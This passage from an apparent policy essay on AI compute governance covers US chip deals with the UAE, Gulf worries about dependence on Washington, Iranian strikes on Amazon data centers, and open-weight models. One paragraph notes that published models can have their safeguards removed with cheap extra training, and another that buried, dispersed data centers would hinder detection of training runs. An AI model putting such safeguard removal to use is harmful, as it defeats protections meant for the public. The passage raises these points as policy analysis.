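The UAE's bargaining power grew. In early talks, G42 wanted 100,000 chips a year. In November 2025 it got permission to buy 35,000 in total, reportedly only after the Commerce Department had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Eight months later it could buy as many as it liked. According to Just Security, the UAE had made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

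Data centers can't explain much of this change, because only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by then. The UAE's investment pledges and wartime support probably mattered more. Its national security adviser had also bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. Hosting may give the UAE more influence later, once American companies depend on sites there.

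The critics wrote in July, before the November rule on remote access, and G42's exemption is due to expire in April 2027. Washington can therefore take back some of what it gave, but not the chips G42 buys in the meantime.

### What hosts fear

Host governments see the control that critics want to keep as a risk. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American AI could lose the service over an unrelated dispute. Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted the security reasons for export controls but resented how Washington applied them and classified their country.

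By June 2026 the US government had restricted some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the Commerce Department had raised concerns that the models could fall into the wrong hands, according to The National (2026). In February, Helberg had promoted Pax Silica as a rejection of "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*), a phrase a Gulf minister could reasonably apply to dependence on Washington.

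Gulf investors are also considering alternatives to American technology. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX recently put more money into a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. Just Security interprets these investments as interest in technology outside the American and Chinese systems. They probably don't reduce dependence on American chips, since a French model would most likely run on them. A host country can become fairly independent in models, but no supplier outside the United States and China yet offers it similar independence in chips.

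### Drones over the data centers

A data center that is independent of Washington can still be attacked by a neighboring country. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites, hitting two in the UAE directly and landing near one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this is believed to be the first time anyone has deliberately attacked data centers from the air. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran chose the Bahrain site to learn what part such centers play in supporting enemy military operations. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but it isn't known whether the strikes affected its work.

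Data centers are easy targets because they depend on outdoor equipment. Winter-Levy pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers kept separate so that one failure doesn't spread. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline.

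For compute governance, the hosts' response may matter more than the damage. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and Reuters has reported that the UAE is splitting up its large campus. Sastry and colleagues had written that underground data centers and training spread across many sites would make large training runs harder to detect. Buried sites still need power lines and give off heat, so they won't be completely hidden from satellites. But inspectors would have more places to visit, and a host would have a believable military reason for keeping the sites secret.

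### Models that anyone can download

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that controls on compute work less well on small users, especially when a model's weights are public. This weakness doesn't depend on where data centers are. They estimated that running a single copy of a leading model might take only a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. Engineers can compress a published model to run on weaker hardware, and they can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, which costs far less than the original run.

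The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can get them without a localization clause. A university in Abu Dhabi built K2-Think on one, and engineers in Malaysia or Brazil could have done the same.

Published models make data centers abroad more important, because once a country has a model for free, the number of chips it controls limits how widely it can use that model. Controls on large chip purchases therefore keep some value.

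Controls on training can act earlier, on the companies that publish the weights. But Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. That is about three times the 300,000 it has approved for Qatar through 2028. If China's chips are all H200s and Qatar's are GB300s, China's have about 1.2 times the total computing power. The approved chips may not all be delivered, and some may go to companies that don't publish models. Any that help train the next published model would improve what every country with its own chips can run, including countries that have never signed a deal with Washington.
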